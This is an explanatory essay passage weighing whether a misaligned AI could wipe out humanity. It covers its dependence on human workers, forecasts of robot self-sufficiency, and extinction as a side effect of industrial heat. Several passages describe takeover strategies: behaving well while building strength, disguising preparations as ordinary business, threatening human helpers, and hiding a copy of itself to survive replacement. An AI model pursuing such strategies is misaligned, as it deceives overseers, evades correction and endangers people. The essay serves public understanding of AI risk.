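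AI Impacts considers several replies. An AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but relying on untested skills would put its future at risk. If it tested them by making chips or running its own electricity grid, people might notice. It could persuade or force the existing workers to carry on, but it would need a great many of them, all over the world.

Another reply is that an AI might not care about surviving. AI Impacts answers that an AI with long-term goals would need to survive to pursue them, and that one without such goals would have less reason to seize power. It accepts that murder-suicide is still possible, since some humans commit it.

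An AI that depends on people to keep its electricity running has a reason not to kill them. This dependence also limits what it could do if it tried, which is what the capacity claim is about. If the electricity failed before the AI had reached the last isolated communities, those people would outlive it. An AI that tried to kill everyone today would probably fail for this reason, even if it was willing to die.

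A commenter complains that AI Impacts never imagines an AI trying to solve these problems. The AI could, for example, hoard spare chips and run them on solar panels, which often last 25 years or more. That might keep a small group of copies running for a long time if they had machines to repair the equipment.

### How many people AI still needs

Cotra calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could keep making more copies of itself after every human had died. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and construct buildings to house the chips. In January 2026 she wrote that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens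 at 10 or 20 percent.

Cotra and Lee explain their disagreement in the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their AI isn't good enough, which could change quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

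If manufacturers made 10,000 good robots this year and doubled their output every year, it would still take them until the fourteenth year to pass a total of 100 million. If each robot wore out in a week, only about 1.6 million would be working at any one time that year. Working machines can also spread more slowly than expected. Six years before the interview, Lee wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since, but they still aren't everywhere.

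Unwritten knowledge, which Ball also worried about, is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if all the employees of the world's chip factories vanished, restarting production with only the machines and textbooks could take decades. Cotra answers that companies will train AI to do these jobs because it is profitable, and that a generally capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

She guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, though nobody has counted them. Once an AI needs only thousands of people, it might manage with a few who are willing or whom it has threatened. If one person in 10,000 worldwide would knowingly help, an AI would have about 820,000 helpers, far fewer than tens of millions but far more than a few thousand. They would also need the right skills and have to be in the right places. Lee doubts that the number of people needed will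 fall to thousands any time soon. Even if a robot did 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there to do the rest.

### Waiting for the factories

An AI that needs people can keep them alive until it no longer needs them. Like the AI in Bostrom's scenario, the AIs that Karnofsky describes on Cold Takes mostly behave themselves while their numbers grow. They might start by having human allies buy property for them, so that people officially owned their headquarters. From there they could expand until humans hesitated to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack some small countries. Cotra also thinks AIs could take over and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work.

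AI Impacts expects an AI's preparations to reveal its plans, but those preparations might look like ordinary business. Companies would pay for a chip factory that ran without staff. An AI that practised running one would be doing what its owners had asked, and nobody could tell from the work alone that it was also preparing to do without them.

Automation would also make it harder for people to recover control. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that a single software update might put millions of robots to work for an AI-enabled adversary. If robots did most repair work, too few trained people might be left to fix the damage after an attack. Vermeer and colleagues recommend favouring specialised robots over general ones and banning some combinations of abilities. Both measures would keep AI dependent on people for longer.

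An adult can outwit small children right away. If an AI has to wait before it can destroy humanity, the task isn't easy in the same sense. The AI might have to do very little except be useful, but for years or decades its success would depend on people continuing to build robots and hand over work, and they could still decide to stop.

Waiting would also be risky for the AI. Companies often replace their leading models within a year, so an AI that planned to wait ten years would have to hide a copy of itself or depend on its successors having the same goals.

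### Extinction as a side effect

An AI might kill everyone without trying to. Soares told Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He worries about what happens when a growing industry needs the same land, water and air as people.

Heat is a good example, because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. At about 20 terawatts, this is too little to warm the planet much. If an AI's industry used a hundred times as much energy, from nuclear reactors for instance, the heat alone would eventually warm the Earth by roughly 3°C, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would. A thousand times as much would probably make most of the planet uninhabitable. An industry that started at today's level and doubled every year would reach that level in ten years.

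It might grow even faster. Epoch AI cites work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in a matter of weeks. Solar power would add less heat than nuclear reactors, but the panels would eventually compete with farms for land. Binder assumes that the robots already exist, so his calculation doesn't settle the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. But it suggests that people might have little time to react once the robots arrived.

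Vermeer writes that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. That is reasonable if people can still respond. If they noticed that an AI's reactors were heating the oceans, they would shut the reactors down, but they couldn't if the AI had irreversible control. Such an AI could therefore cause extinction as a side effect, without aiming at it. It also wouldn't need a plan for finding the last few thousand people, because a remote island offers some protection from an attack but none from a change to the whole atmosphere.

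This version does need the AI's control to last for as long as the industry keeps growing, and the AI must have no wish to leave room for us. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares discusses the objection that plenty of horses remain even though people no longer need them for work. He answers that they survive because some people like them. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, so being liked saved some horses but not most. Soares agrees that an AI that cared about humans in this way wouldn't kill us, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build one.

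People might also lose control without any AI having to outwit them. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks that AI could drive humanity extinct quickly, through a rogue system, or slowly, through what he and his colleagues call "gradual disempowerment". In the slow version, companies and governments might hand AI one job after another because it does each of them better, until people can no longer take any of them back.
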